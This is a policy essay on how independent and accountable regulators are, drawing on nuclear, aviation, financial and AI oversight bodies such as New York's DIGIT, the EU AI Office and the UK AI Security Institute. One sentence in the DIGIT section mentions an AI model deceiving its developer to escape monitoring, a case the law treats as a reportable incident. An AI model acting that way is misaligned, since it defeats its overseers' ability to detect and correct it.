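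NISA's main weaknesses were that it was not separate from the ministry promoting the nuclear industry and that it lacked long-serving experts of its own. In 2012 Japan replaced it with a commission outside that ministry and restricted the commission's staff from returning to jobs that promote nuclear power. A no-instruction rule alone would have left NISA just as dependent on TEPCO's engineers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

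Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. It had left much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf, as American law allows.

In its final report, published in September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and that the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual didn't know this. The people who did the FAA's checking were Boeing employees. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own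 engineers.

Of these cases, the FAA's behaviour after the first crash most closely resembles forbearance. Its staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Grounding it would have been expensive immediately, whereas the fix might have been ready before another crash. The committee blamed Boeing and the FAA's management for how they handled the aircraft, and its argument didn't rely on the White House having given an order.

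Politicians helped create the conditions for the crashes, since Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more. But after the second crash, President Trump announced the grounding, a day after the FAA had said it saw no basis for one. The FAA explained that new evidence had come in. The president can dismiss the FAA's head, so defenders of elected control might see the grounding as a success, though most other countries had already acted. Politicians seem to be stricter than regulators when a danger is all over the news, but no help when it is described in a technical document that few people have read.

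The company employees who checked the software for the FAA lacked protection from their employer, which they needed more than protection from the president. The FAA also lacked an engineer with the time and information to examine the software as a whole. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

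### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. The *Financial Times* had reported on suspicious accounting there for years. In February 2019 BaFin responded to one set of reports by banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

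ESMA, the EU's securities agency, reviewed BaFin's handling of the company's accounts in November 2020. Germany had a two-stage system in which a private panel examined companies' accounts and BaFin stepped in if that didn't work. ESMA found that the two bodies had different ideas about who was supposed to deal with fraud, and that secrecy rules limited what they could tell each other. Its review left out the ban on betting against the company's shares, which ESMA itself had endorsed, so it was not a detached critic.

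ESMA found a heightened risk that the finance ministry would influence BaFin, because BaFin reported to the ministry often and in detail, sometimes before taking action. ESMA didn't show that the ministry had protected Wirecard. Chancellor Angela Merkel promoted the company's plans on a trip to China in 2019, which shows that Wirecard had support in government, but not that BaFin was following the government's wishes. ESMA also criticised BaFin for knowing too little about its employees' shareholdings. In January 2021 BaFin reported an employee to prosecutors on suspicion of insider trading in a product linked to Wirecard.

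This case is a problem for anyone who relies on independence scores. Hanretty and Koop used BaFin as an example of a regulator with high independence in practice. They calculated that for Greece's securities regulator to match it, Greece would need to become as law-abiding as Norway and also adopt some of the strongest legal protections in their sample. Their measure concerns independence from politicians, and it may have been accurate. But BaFin's worst mistake seems to have been its habit of seeing a company's critics as a threat to the market when they were the best source of information about the company.

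No single body had both the duty and the power to find out whether the money existed. At the end of 2021 Germany abolished the private panel's role and gave BaFin direct powers to investigate accounts. It did not make BaFin independent of the ministry. Judging from ESMA's findings, independence would have been at most part of the remedy.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve has almost every protection that supporters of independence recommend, including 14-year terms for its governors, protection from removal and its own source of funding. It was also a main supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The first official estimate of the cost to the deposit insurance fund was about $20 billion.

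Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review seven weeks later. The examiners had found many of the bank's problems. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. But the examiners were slow to turn warnings into penalties or orders. Some of them told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion, although no written policy required either.

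Barr traced this partly to politics. In 2018, after lobbying by Silicon Valley Bank and other banks, Congress relaxed the rules for banks of this size. The Federal Reserve's board then relaxed them further than the law required. Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, a Trump appointee, favoured lighter supervision and rejected the review's conclusions. Barr, a Biden appointee, had his own reasons for blaming Quarles. But the Government Accountability Office, which could read the files, also found that the Federal Reserve had been too slow to escalate.

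If Barr is right, politicians influenced the supervision of this bank through a law and an appointment, the channels that defenders of independence usually recommend. Removal protection doesn't block either channel, and arguably shouldn't. The examiners were also cautious, but no one outside the Federal Reserve stopped them from acting on the 31 warnings. They lacked a rule or a superior requiring them to act by a certain date.

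### A better test

In all four cases the harm came mainly from dependence on the industry or from the regulator's own reluctance to act. Politicians mattered most through general policy, such as promoting nuclear power or lightening the rules for banks. These cases don't show that a ban on political instructions is useless. Instructions given by telephone leave few traces, and all four cases come from rich democracies where an open order to spare a company would be a scandal. The ban may be one reason such orders are rare in countries that have it.

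Judging by the statistics and the cases together, independence from politicians probably makes regulators somewhat stricter but does little about capture or timidity. The size of the benefit is unknown. Some of the reforms behind the largest estimate were probably a reaction to the financial crisis, so that estimate may include a recovery that would have happened anyway. There is even less evidence on whether audits or other outside checks improve a regulator's decisions, since none of the statistical studies measured them.

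The *Slaughter* ruling of June 2026 has made a better study possible. State examiners take turns with the Federal Reserve in examining state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in examining other state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve's governors have kept their protection from removal for now, while the FDIC's directors have probably lost whatever protection they had. Researchers could measure how much stricter the federal examiners are than the state ones in each group, before and after the ruling. If the threat of dismissal makes supervisors lenient, the gap should shrink at FDIC-examined banks, especially before elections. Researchers could then follow the banks for several more years to see whether the leniency led to costlier failures.

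A small or missing effect would be hard to interpret. The law never spelled out removal protection for the FDIC's directors, so they may not have lost much, and the White House's 2025 order on independent agencies covers bank supervision at both institutions. The study's method also wouldn't work for reactors or aircraft, where disasters are too rare for statistical comparison. A measure that might work in all these fields is the time between a regulator's staff recording a serious danger and the regulator ordering someone to fix it. NISA issued no such order in the five years after 2006. Researchers with access to the files could compare these delays across regulators with different legal protections, and between regulators that let an outside auditor read the same files and those that don't.

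## Can outsiders review a technical decision without taking it over?

The owners of a closed bank will want someone to check whether the supervisor was right. A process review may let a bad decision stand, while a merits review requires the reviewer to redo the supervisor's work, usually with less expertise. People who agree that ministers shouldn't give supervisors orders still disagree about which kind of review to allow after a decision.

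Most countries use several forms of review at once, in addition to any state audit.

| Form of review | When | What the reviewer sees | Process or merits | What the reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and published reasons | Before and just after a decision | Whatever the regulator publishes | Either | Nothing directly |
| Standing expert committee | Before a decision | The technical file | Merits | Nothing directly, but the regulator gets the advice in time to use it |
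| Internal appeal panel | Within months | The decision, the firm's objections and the regulator's replies | Process, plus obvious errors | Can make the regulator reconsider |
| Court | Months or years later | The evidence in the case | Full review of the law, light review of technical judgements | Can annul the decision |
| Complaints body | After the regulator has answered the complaint | Papers from both sides | Mostly process | Can recommend a remedy |
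| Parliamentary hearing | Usually after a failure | Testimony and other people's reports | Either | Can press for new laws or new leaders |
| Periodic assessment | At fixed intervals | Confidential files and staff | Overall performance | Can recommend reforms |
| One-off inquiry | After a failure | Any relevant file it asks for | Mostly process | Can recommend reforms |

### Review before the decision

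A regulator that consults the public on a draft rule can learn of its mistakes while they are still easy to fix. But consulting on whether to close a particular bank risks a run. The regulator can publish its reasons afterwards, which lets outsiders compare one decision with another, but they see only the evidence it chose to include.

A standing committee of experts can examine confidential evidence before a regulator decides. In the United States, Congress established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards by law in 1957. The committee has up to 15 specialists in fields such as reactor physics and materials. It reviews applications for reactor licences and advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which makes the decision. The committee publishes its advice and holds most of its meetings in public, but it can close them to protect trade secrets or security information.

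This is merits review, because the members ask whether the reactor is safe. In 2020 they were examining a small reactor that the company NuScale had designed to cool itself without electric power. They pointed out that steam inside it would condense into water without boron, the element that damps the nuclear reaction. If enough of that water flowed into the core, the reaction could restart. NuScale changed the design. The committee supported its certification but asked for further work on the problem, and the NRC kept control of the decision.

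The NRC can ignore the committee's advice, and a president can narrow the committee's work. In a May 2025 order on nuclear licensing, President Trump told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. This may be sensible for another copy of a familiar reactor, but it requires someone to decide what counts as novel before the experts have looked, and the hazards that most need their attention may be ones nobody has noticed.

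### The ECB's appeal panel

A bank that objects to an ECB supervisory decision can take it to the Administrative Board of Review. The panel's five members and two alternates have experience of bank supervision but can't be current staff of the ECB, a national supervisor or any other public institution. The ECB's *Administrative Board of Review*, an account of the panel's first ten years, explains that anyone directly affected by a decision may apply. The panel has two months to give an opinion, and in many cases it holds a hearing first. The ECB's Supervisory Board must consider the opinion but can reject it.

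According to the ECB, the panel checks whether the decision followed due process, complied with the law and rested on appropriate reasons. It also looks for misuse of power, manifest errors and manifestly disproportionate measures. Because an error must be manifest, the panel can say that the supervisor has misread a bank's accounts, but it leaves the decision alone if competent supervisors could disagree about whether the bank will fail.

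Within that limit, the panel has pressed the ECB hardest on its reasons, asking for fuller explanations of measures that intrude more on a bank. In one case, a national law set a flat charge for banks that exceeded limits on large exposures. The panel concluded that the ECB couldn't apply the flat amount without explaining why it was proportionate. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, later annulled the ECB's decision because the ECB had treated the charge as automatic and had not examined the circumstances of the case.

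From 2014 to 2025 the panel finalised 44 opinions, according to ECB figures. It found eight requests inadmissible, proposed an identical decision in 24 cases and proposed some change in the other 12, sometimes only to the reasoning. In the first three calendar years it proposed changes in seven of the 12 admissible cases. From 2023 to 2025 it proposed no change to the substance of the decision in any of the ten admissible cases. The ECB may have learned to justify its decisions better, the panel may have become more deferential, or banks may be bringing weaker cases. Outsiders can't tell which, because the opinions are confidential.

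The panel also sees very few decisions. In 2025 it gave five opinions, while the ECB took 2,549 decisions about individual banks. Nearly half of those were checks on whether managers were fit for their jobs, and many of the rest presumably gave banks what they had asked for. The ECB confirms that a bank can also skip the panel and go straight to court. The panel's main limitation, which courts share, is that it has to wait for someone to object, so it won't see a decision to leave a failing bank open.

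### How closely courts look

EU judges decide for themselves what the law means, but they review complex technical assessments more lightly, without asking whether they would have reached the same conclusion as the regulator. In the merger case *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the European Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the regulator's conclusion.

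The Court of Justice enforced this limit against a lower court in *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023). Crédit Lyonnais, a French bank, wanted to leave some savings deposits out of a calculation of how much it had borrowed, because the bank had to pass the money to a public institution. The ECB allowed the bank to exclude only some of them, fearing that in a crisis it might have to repay savers before it got the money back. The General Court found the ECB's analysis inadequate and annulled the refusal to exclude the rest. The Court of Justice reversed the ruling because the General Court had substituted its own assessment for the ECB's.

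Light review can still expose a bad decision. In 1991 the Court of Justice considered a Munich university's attempt to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The European Commission had refused because its expert group thought a European microscope would do as well. The court found that the Commission always followed this group's advice, and that nothing showed its members knew enough about the sciences in which the university would use the microscope. It struck down the refusal without deciding for itself whether the European microscope was as good.

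Bank cases often end in a similar way. Petit and Beck (2024), in *10 years of Banking Union case law*, report that the General Court annulled, mostly on procedural grounds, several decisions by the Single Resolution Board on how much banks must pay into a fund for handling bank failures. The board can usually issue a similar bill with a better explanation, so a bank may win its case and still have to pay, but the explanation lets it check the calculation. Petit and Beck also found that lawsuits over the ECB's fines made its method for setting them more transparent.

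American courts seemed to move in the opposite direction in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring-fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. Lower courts had upheld the rule under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best interpretation themselves.

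*Loper Bright* is about what laws mean, and the Administrative Procedure Act still requires judges to defer to agencies on facts and policy. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about the NRC's assumption that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity, the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The court has not overruled that decision. American judges therefore now treat legal and technical questions much as EU judges do.

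The two kinds of question are hard to tell apart. Suppose a law bans AI models that pose "a serious danger to the public". Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a factual question, so a judge would defer to the regulator. Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic is "a serious danger" is the most important value judgement in the case, but it looks like a question about what the law means, so an American judge might now answer it alone.

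Congress can avoid this because, under *Loper Bright*, a law may give an agency the power to define a term, or may use flexible words such as "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. Legislators who want a regulator to decide how much danger is acceptable should say so explicitly in the law.

### London Capital & Finance

A one-off inquiry can examine the leniency that courts and appeal panels miss. London Capital & Finance (LCF), a British firm authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), raised more than £237 million by selling bonds to 11,625 people. The bonds themselves were unregulated, but LCF advertised its authorisation, which reassured many investors. LCF collapsed in January 2019, and its administrators later estimated that investors might recover as little as 25% of their money.

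The Treasury ordered an independent inquiry, and the FCA appointed Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, to lead it. Her team received more than 45,000 FCA documents and interviewed 28 employees, as well as former staff and board members (Gloster, 2020, *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation*). She could not compel anyone to attend an interview, but nobody refused.

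These files and interviews showed what the FCA had known. One person had called the FCA at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns about LCF. The FCA's advertising team had objected to LCF's promotions six times in 2016 and 2017, but treated each breach as a separate problem. An official considering LCF's application for wider permissions received an anonymous letter alleging fraud and did nothing, and later told the inquiry that fraud was "principally a matter for the police". LCF's business plan put its income from regulated business in 2015 and 2016 at zero, which should have made someone ask why it wanted to be authorised.

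Gloster also explained why so many people had missed the signs, and didn't need to know more about finance than the FCA to do so. The FCA's guidance didn't make clear whether call handlers should pass on allegations about a firm's unregulated business. The official with the anonymous letter had no accounting qualification and had learned to read company accounts mainly on the job. Of the two employees who eventually recognised the danger in 2018, one was a qualified accountant and the other had a background in law enforcement.

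Gloster thought that earlier action might have reduced investors' losses, but she did not decide whether the FCA's failures had caused them. Nor did she examine whether the FCA had been right to put its effort elsewhere after it took over supervising about 50,000 firms from another regulator in 2014. When the FCA accused her of using hindsight, she replied that she had judged it by what it knew, or should have known, at the time. That is a good defence of how she judged each step, but the Treasury had still chosen this case because the firm collapsed, and nobody counted how many sound firms had also attracted accusations of fraud.

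A legal right to see a regulator's files is less useful if the regulator can't find them. The inquiry was slow, partly because the FCA struggled to search its own computer systems. It handed over about 3,500 overlooked documents a week after the report was originally due, and another 454 two months later. Gloster did not think the delays were deliberate.

The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked for an investigation in March 2019, and two years later, after the inquiry, the committee questioned Gloster, the FCA's current and former heads, and a minister. The committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021) relied heavily on Gloster's work but also examined what the FCA had done since. It criticised the FCA for choosing the head of its reform programme from only two internal candidates, when the successful one had been responsible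 for areas that Gloster criticised. The committee had no power to reverse the appointment, though it could embarrass the FCA over it.

Questions about a bank that is still open can be dangerous to discuss in public. The 2013 regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor therefore requires the chair of its Supervisory Board, on request, to hold confidential discussions with the leaders of the responsible committee in the European Parliament. These politicians can't tell voters what they heard, so voters have to trust that they asked the right questions.

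Hundreds of investors also complained about the FCA's handling of LCF. The Complaints Commissioner (2022), who reviews complaints about Britain's financial regulators, accepted 440 of these complaints. The FCA normally investigates a complaint first, and the commissioner then reviews its answer. She could not examine the government's compensation scheme, which paid eligible investors 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000.

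Complaints can also reveal a problem before it becomes a scandal. In 2016, almost three years before LCF collapsed, an earlier commissioner warned the FCA that authorised firms didn't have to tell customers when the compensation scheme or the financial ombudsman didn't cover a product. Nobody outside the FCA had the power to make it act on the warning.

### Regular assessment in Australia

Australia decided to assess its financial regulators regularly instead of waiting for a collapse. Money Management's *Regulator set up to monitor ASIC and APRA* traces the idea to the Hayne Royal Commission, a public inquiry into misconduct in the financial industry. In 2021 parliament created the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority to judge the "effectiveness and capability" of the securities regulator, ASIC, and the banking regulator, APRA. Under the original plan, three independent appointees would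 report to parliament every two years, according to Investor Daily's *Bill to deliver regular reviews of ASIC and APRA passes*.

An assessor with this remit can examine how a regulator trains its staff or uses its data without ruling on whether it should have closed a particular bank. The assessor can also work with confidential material. The founding Act (Commonwealth of Australia, 2023) restricts the use and disclosure of protected information but allows some disclosure in the public interest.

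Australia's Financial Regulator Assessment Authority reported on the securities regulator, ASIC, in 2022 and on the prudential regulator, APRA, in 2023. The government then decided to reduce the reviews to one every five years, and the next report is due by 30 June 2028. The authority has a secretariat inside the Treasury, but the government still has to appoint a new panel before the assessments can start. A serious weakness that develops just after one report could go unexamined until the next.

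The authority also risked exposing ASIC to political influence from the beginning. The treasurer said that in its first year it would help ensure that ASIC met the government's published expectations and supported the recovery from COVID-19. If ASIC feared a poor assessment for disappointing the government, it might treat those expectations much like instructions.

### What one wrong decision proves

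Suppose an authority tests AI models for a dangerous ability. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and 5% of all models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 140 flagged models, 45 (about 32%) are dangerous.

If the authority blocks every flagged model, about two thirds of the models it blocks will be safe, and developers could truthfully complain that most of its blocks are mistakes. But it would also stop 45 dangerous releases while blocking 95 safe ones, which is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a needless block. The ratio is surely much higher for a model that could help to start an epidemic.

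The same authority will clear five dangerous models in every 1,000 it reviews, even if everyone follows the procedure perfectly. A careless authority that catches only 60% of dangerous models will clear 20. Over 100 decisions, the careful authority has a 39% chance of clearing at least one dangerous model, and the careless one 87%. One such mistake is therefore only weak evidence of carelessness. Three or more would be much stronger evidence, because the careful authority has about a 1% chance of making that many and the careless one about 32%.

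These figures are invented, and nobody yet knows the error rates of real tests for dangerous abilities. With only a few leading developers, an authority could take years to make 100 decisions. Its record of mistakes would also be incomplete unless someone retested the models it blocked.

A reviewer who has only one decision to examine will learn more from the reasoning than from the outcome. Within weeks, whatever happens to the model later, the reviewer can check whether the authority ran the test properly, knew the error rates, and explained why it followed or overrode the result. In the LCF case, the FCA ignored repeated, detailed warnings about the firm, which was strong evidence of bad supervision. Failing to spot one fraudulent firm among 50,000 would not have proved that the FCA was a bad regulator.

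### Whether review makes experts timid

The fear that audits make examiners defensive extends to other kinds of review. During the LCF inquiry, one senior manager's representatives argued that criticising people hired to fix a troubled organisation would discourage others from taking such jobs. Gloster replied that willingness to do a difficult job doesn't remove accountability, and that the FCA itself expects managers at regulated firms to take responsibility for failures. This is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't show that criticism won't discourage people from taking these jobs.

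There is some evidence that court review makes regulators timid. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst studied the US car safety regulator after courts began to reject its rules. In 1972, judges sent back a rule on automatic crash protection because it didn't specify the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The regulator gradually turned from writing ambitious rules to ordering recalls, which were easier to defend in court but, in Mashaw and Harfst's view, did less for safety.

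This history covers only one agency, and broader evidence is less worrying. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), examined federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 and found little sign that courts and procedural requirements had seriously slowed it overall. But we can't tell from a count of rules whether the rules that were issued became weaker, or whether examiners became slower to act against individual firms.

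A regulator can also be timid when hardly anyone is reviewing it. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA's "culture of risk aversion" in using its powers over advertising, and told it to intervene more often. The FCA had developed that culture before the committee's inquiry.

The effect of a review probably depends on who can start it. Firms bring most appeals and lawsuits, usually because they think the regulator has been too strict. Complaints and inquiries tend to follow losses, so they mostly criticise leniency. If a supervisor expects a challenge only from the bank, it has a reason to keep gathering evidence while the bank gets weaker. Giving people harmed by leniency a comparable way to complain would make the pressure more even, though examiners might then spend more time writing defences of their decisions. The European Supervisory Authorities address part of this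 problem by asking that appeals be timely and not unduly delay urgent action.

To test whether outside review makes examiners timid, a regulator could randomly choose half of its examination teams, tell those teams in advance that an outside panel will review their decisions, and leave the rest unreviewed. Researchers would compare how quickly the two groups acted on warnings, how often managers softened the examiners' recommendations, and how often each group was too strict or too lenient. The critics of review would be right if the reviewed teams acted later and were no more accurate. But if those teams acted just as quickly and made fewer mistakes, fear of timidity would be a poor reason to keep reviewers out.

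This would take too long for reactors or AI models, because regulators make few decisions about them. Researchers could instead give examiners old case files with the outcomes removed, and tell a random half that a panel would read and criticise their recommendations. That study would take months instead of years, but it could show only what examiners recommend on paper, when no company is threatening to sue.

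## How independent and accountable today's AI oversight bodies are

Governments have set up several public bodies to monitor or test the most capable AI models. Four of the most important, in the United States and Europe, are each part of a larger public body, and none has the legal protection that the Basel Committee expects bank supervisors to have. They differ a great deal in what they can require developers to do and in who can check their work.

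Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The developer thinks its safeguards are adequate and plans to release the model next week. A politician might want the model released because of jobs or competition with China, or blocked because the company has criticised the government. What happens next depends heavily on where the developer operates.

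### New York's DIGIT

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the act.

The law's final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, puts DIGIT inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT reports to the department's superintendent, whom the governor appoints with the state senate's consent. The Act doesn't bar the superintendent or the governor from instructing DIGIT, and it doesn't protect DIGIT's head from dismissal. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire herself (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov.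 Hochul announces*, 2026). Voters will know whom to blame if DIGIT fails, which is what defenders of elected control want.

Large developers pay for DIGIT. The department divides the costs among them and can penalise a company that doesn't pay, so a developer can't punish DIGIT by withholding money. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If eight developers shared that equally, each would pay $1.3 million, which is little for a company with revenue above $500 million. But the money goes through the state budget, so a governor and legislature who disliked DIGIT's work could still cut its spending.

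DIGIT couldn't stop the release in the example. The developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of the release and follow its own published safety framework. If that framework allowed the release, the developer would probably have complied with the Act. DIGIT can write rules to carry out the Act and may ask for more reporting, but the only fines it can impose itself are $1,000 a day for failing to register properly. If a large developer commits a more serious violation, such as breaking its own framework, the state attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

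The attorney general's role is the Act's best protection against political favours. New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who wanted to spare a developer could press the superintendent but couldn't order the attorney general to drop a case. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review. The weak point is that the attorney general may lack information, because DIGIT must consider passing on incident reports but doesn't have to do so. The attorney general's office can also get information through its portal for whistleblowers at technology companies.

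DIGIT may learn about some dangers late. Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. But under the Act, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen could therefore have no duty to file an incident report until someone was hurt. The Act is stricter about a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Such deception counts as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

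Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. So are the summaries of risks from internal model use that large developers must send, normally every three months. From 2028 DIGIT will give the governor and leading legislators an annual report that combines and anonymises information about incidents. There are so few developers that if only one has a serious incident in a year, DIGIT will struggle to describe it usefully without revealing the company.

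New York's state auditor, the elected comptroller, can audit state departments, and the RAISE Act doesn't exempt DIGIT. But the Act doesn't expressly give the comptroller access to the confidential reports, though it could have done so in one sentence. It requires DIGIT to restrict the reports on internal use to authorised personnel, and lets DIGIT decide when to share reports with other public bodies. The comptroller could therefore have a mandate to audit DIGIT without being able to see the documents, as happened to the European Court of Auditors at the ECB.

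Companies can contest DIGIT's penalties at a hearing, and the attorney general has to persuade a judge. People harmed by a lax decision have no equivalent right, because the Act doesn't let private parties sue over violations.

New York is also trying to build expertise outside the companies. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. According to The Paypers, it is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. The centre's independence will depend partly on who gave the money and what they can ask for in return.

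The most serious political threat to DIGIT comes from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House told Spangler that the most restrictive states shouldn't dictate national policy. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also says the Act is in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. A rule against giving DIGIT instructions would not help it if a court or Congress removed its powers.

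DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and developers' reporting duties start in January. It is too early to say how DIGIT will behave.

### Where Illinois's audits fit

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles New York's law but adds independent audits of whether developers comply. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits every year, beginning in 2028.

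These audits fill a gap in New York's approach because an auditor in Illinois can check whether a developer carried out the safety measures it described, while DIGIT will read the description. Large developers tend to publish one framework for all their markets, so an auditor who finds that a company ignored its framework may also have found a violation of New York law.

But the audits examine companies, not the officials who receive the findings. In the example, the Illinois auditor could confirm that the developer ran its pathogen tests properly, and the developer would pass its audit even if DIGIT then left the results unread for a year.

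### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, as part of its digital department. The Commission chooses the office's head, funds it from the EU budget and can reorganise it. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French or German minister has no right to tell the AI Office to spare a national champion. No such rule stops the commissioner in charge of technology from doing so, because the office's staff work for the Commission.

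That commissioner may have reasons to be lenient. The Commission promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The AI Office itself must encourage AI as well as police it. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position before Fukushima. The comparison is inexact because the AI Office mostly polices foreign companies, which have less political support in Europe than Japan's electricity companies had at home. It would apply better to a European developer.

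The AI Office is nevertheless the most powerful of the four bodies. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, about a hundred times the largest penalty for a repeat violation in New York.

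The developer in the example wouldn't need the AI Office's approval to release its model, but it would have to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass a threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI Office should therefore know that a large model is coming, and could investigate before the release if it moved quickly.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The Commission selects the members, who must publish their interests and may not seek or take instructions from anyone in this work. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The AI Office then decides whether to investigate, and the AI Act has no similar rule against instructions for the officials who make that decision. The rule for the panel still has some value, because a commissioner who wanted to ignore a danger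 would have to do so after independent experts had recorded it.

The EU's outside checks are stronger than its internal protections. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which can review the merits of a fine and cancel, reduce or increase it. Judges will probably defer to the AI Office, however, on whether the model was dangerous. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that is far too drastic a response to one bad decision about a model.

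The European Court of Auditors can also audit the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and has a treaty right to the documents it needs. The court's audits of the ECB are limited to "operational efficiency", but no comparable limit applies to its audits of the Commission. It already has some experience with AI, having published an audit of the Commission's AI investment policy in 2024. It could examine how long the AI Office takes to answer an alert from the scientific panel without deciding whether any particular model is safe.

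National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, such as those on AI used in hiring or medical devices. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This is weaker than the "complete independence" that EU law requires of data protection authorities. Article 70 doesn't expressly ban instructions to an authority or protect its head from dismissal, and a government could plausibly argue that it allows an authority to be part of a ministry. The courts may eventually interpret it as requiring more independence.

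The AI Act does set a higher standard for authorities that check certain sensitive uses of AI, such as those by police and border guards. A country must give this work to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions. This makes sense because the government is the customer in these cases, which creates a conflict of interest. The European Court of Justice raised the same concern in its 2010 data protection ruling.

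The weaker duty matters less for frontier models, since national authorities don't supervise them. The Commission could enforce the rules on those models only from 2 August 2026. Before that, the AI Office oversaw the drafting of a voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers signed but Meta refused to. The code shows that the office can negotiate with companies, but four months of enforcement powers is too short to tell whether it will confront them.

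### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and gave it no statutory powers. Its work includes testing leading AI systems before release. Ministers control its budget and leadership, and can close it. AISI says it is designed like a startup inside government. In mid-2026 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister on AI.

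On 21 July 2026 the government announced that it was abolishing the science and technology ministry, which the institute had been part of. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that responsibility for AI policy and for engagement with the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. A separate AI taskforce, meant to unlock economic growth, would sit in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Reports that the institute has moved to the prime minister's office are therefore close to the truth, but they conflate the transfer of responsibilities to the Cabinet Office with the plan for the taskforce.

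The move could help the institute get a warning to the prime minister quickly. It also puts the people who test models nearer to a team whose job is to promote growth. The legal position is much the same, because a minister could already have suppressed an unwelcome finding before the reorganisation. To detect a practical change, one could compare how often, how soon and how bluntly the institute published problems with named models before and after July 2026.

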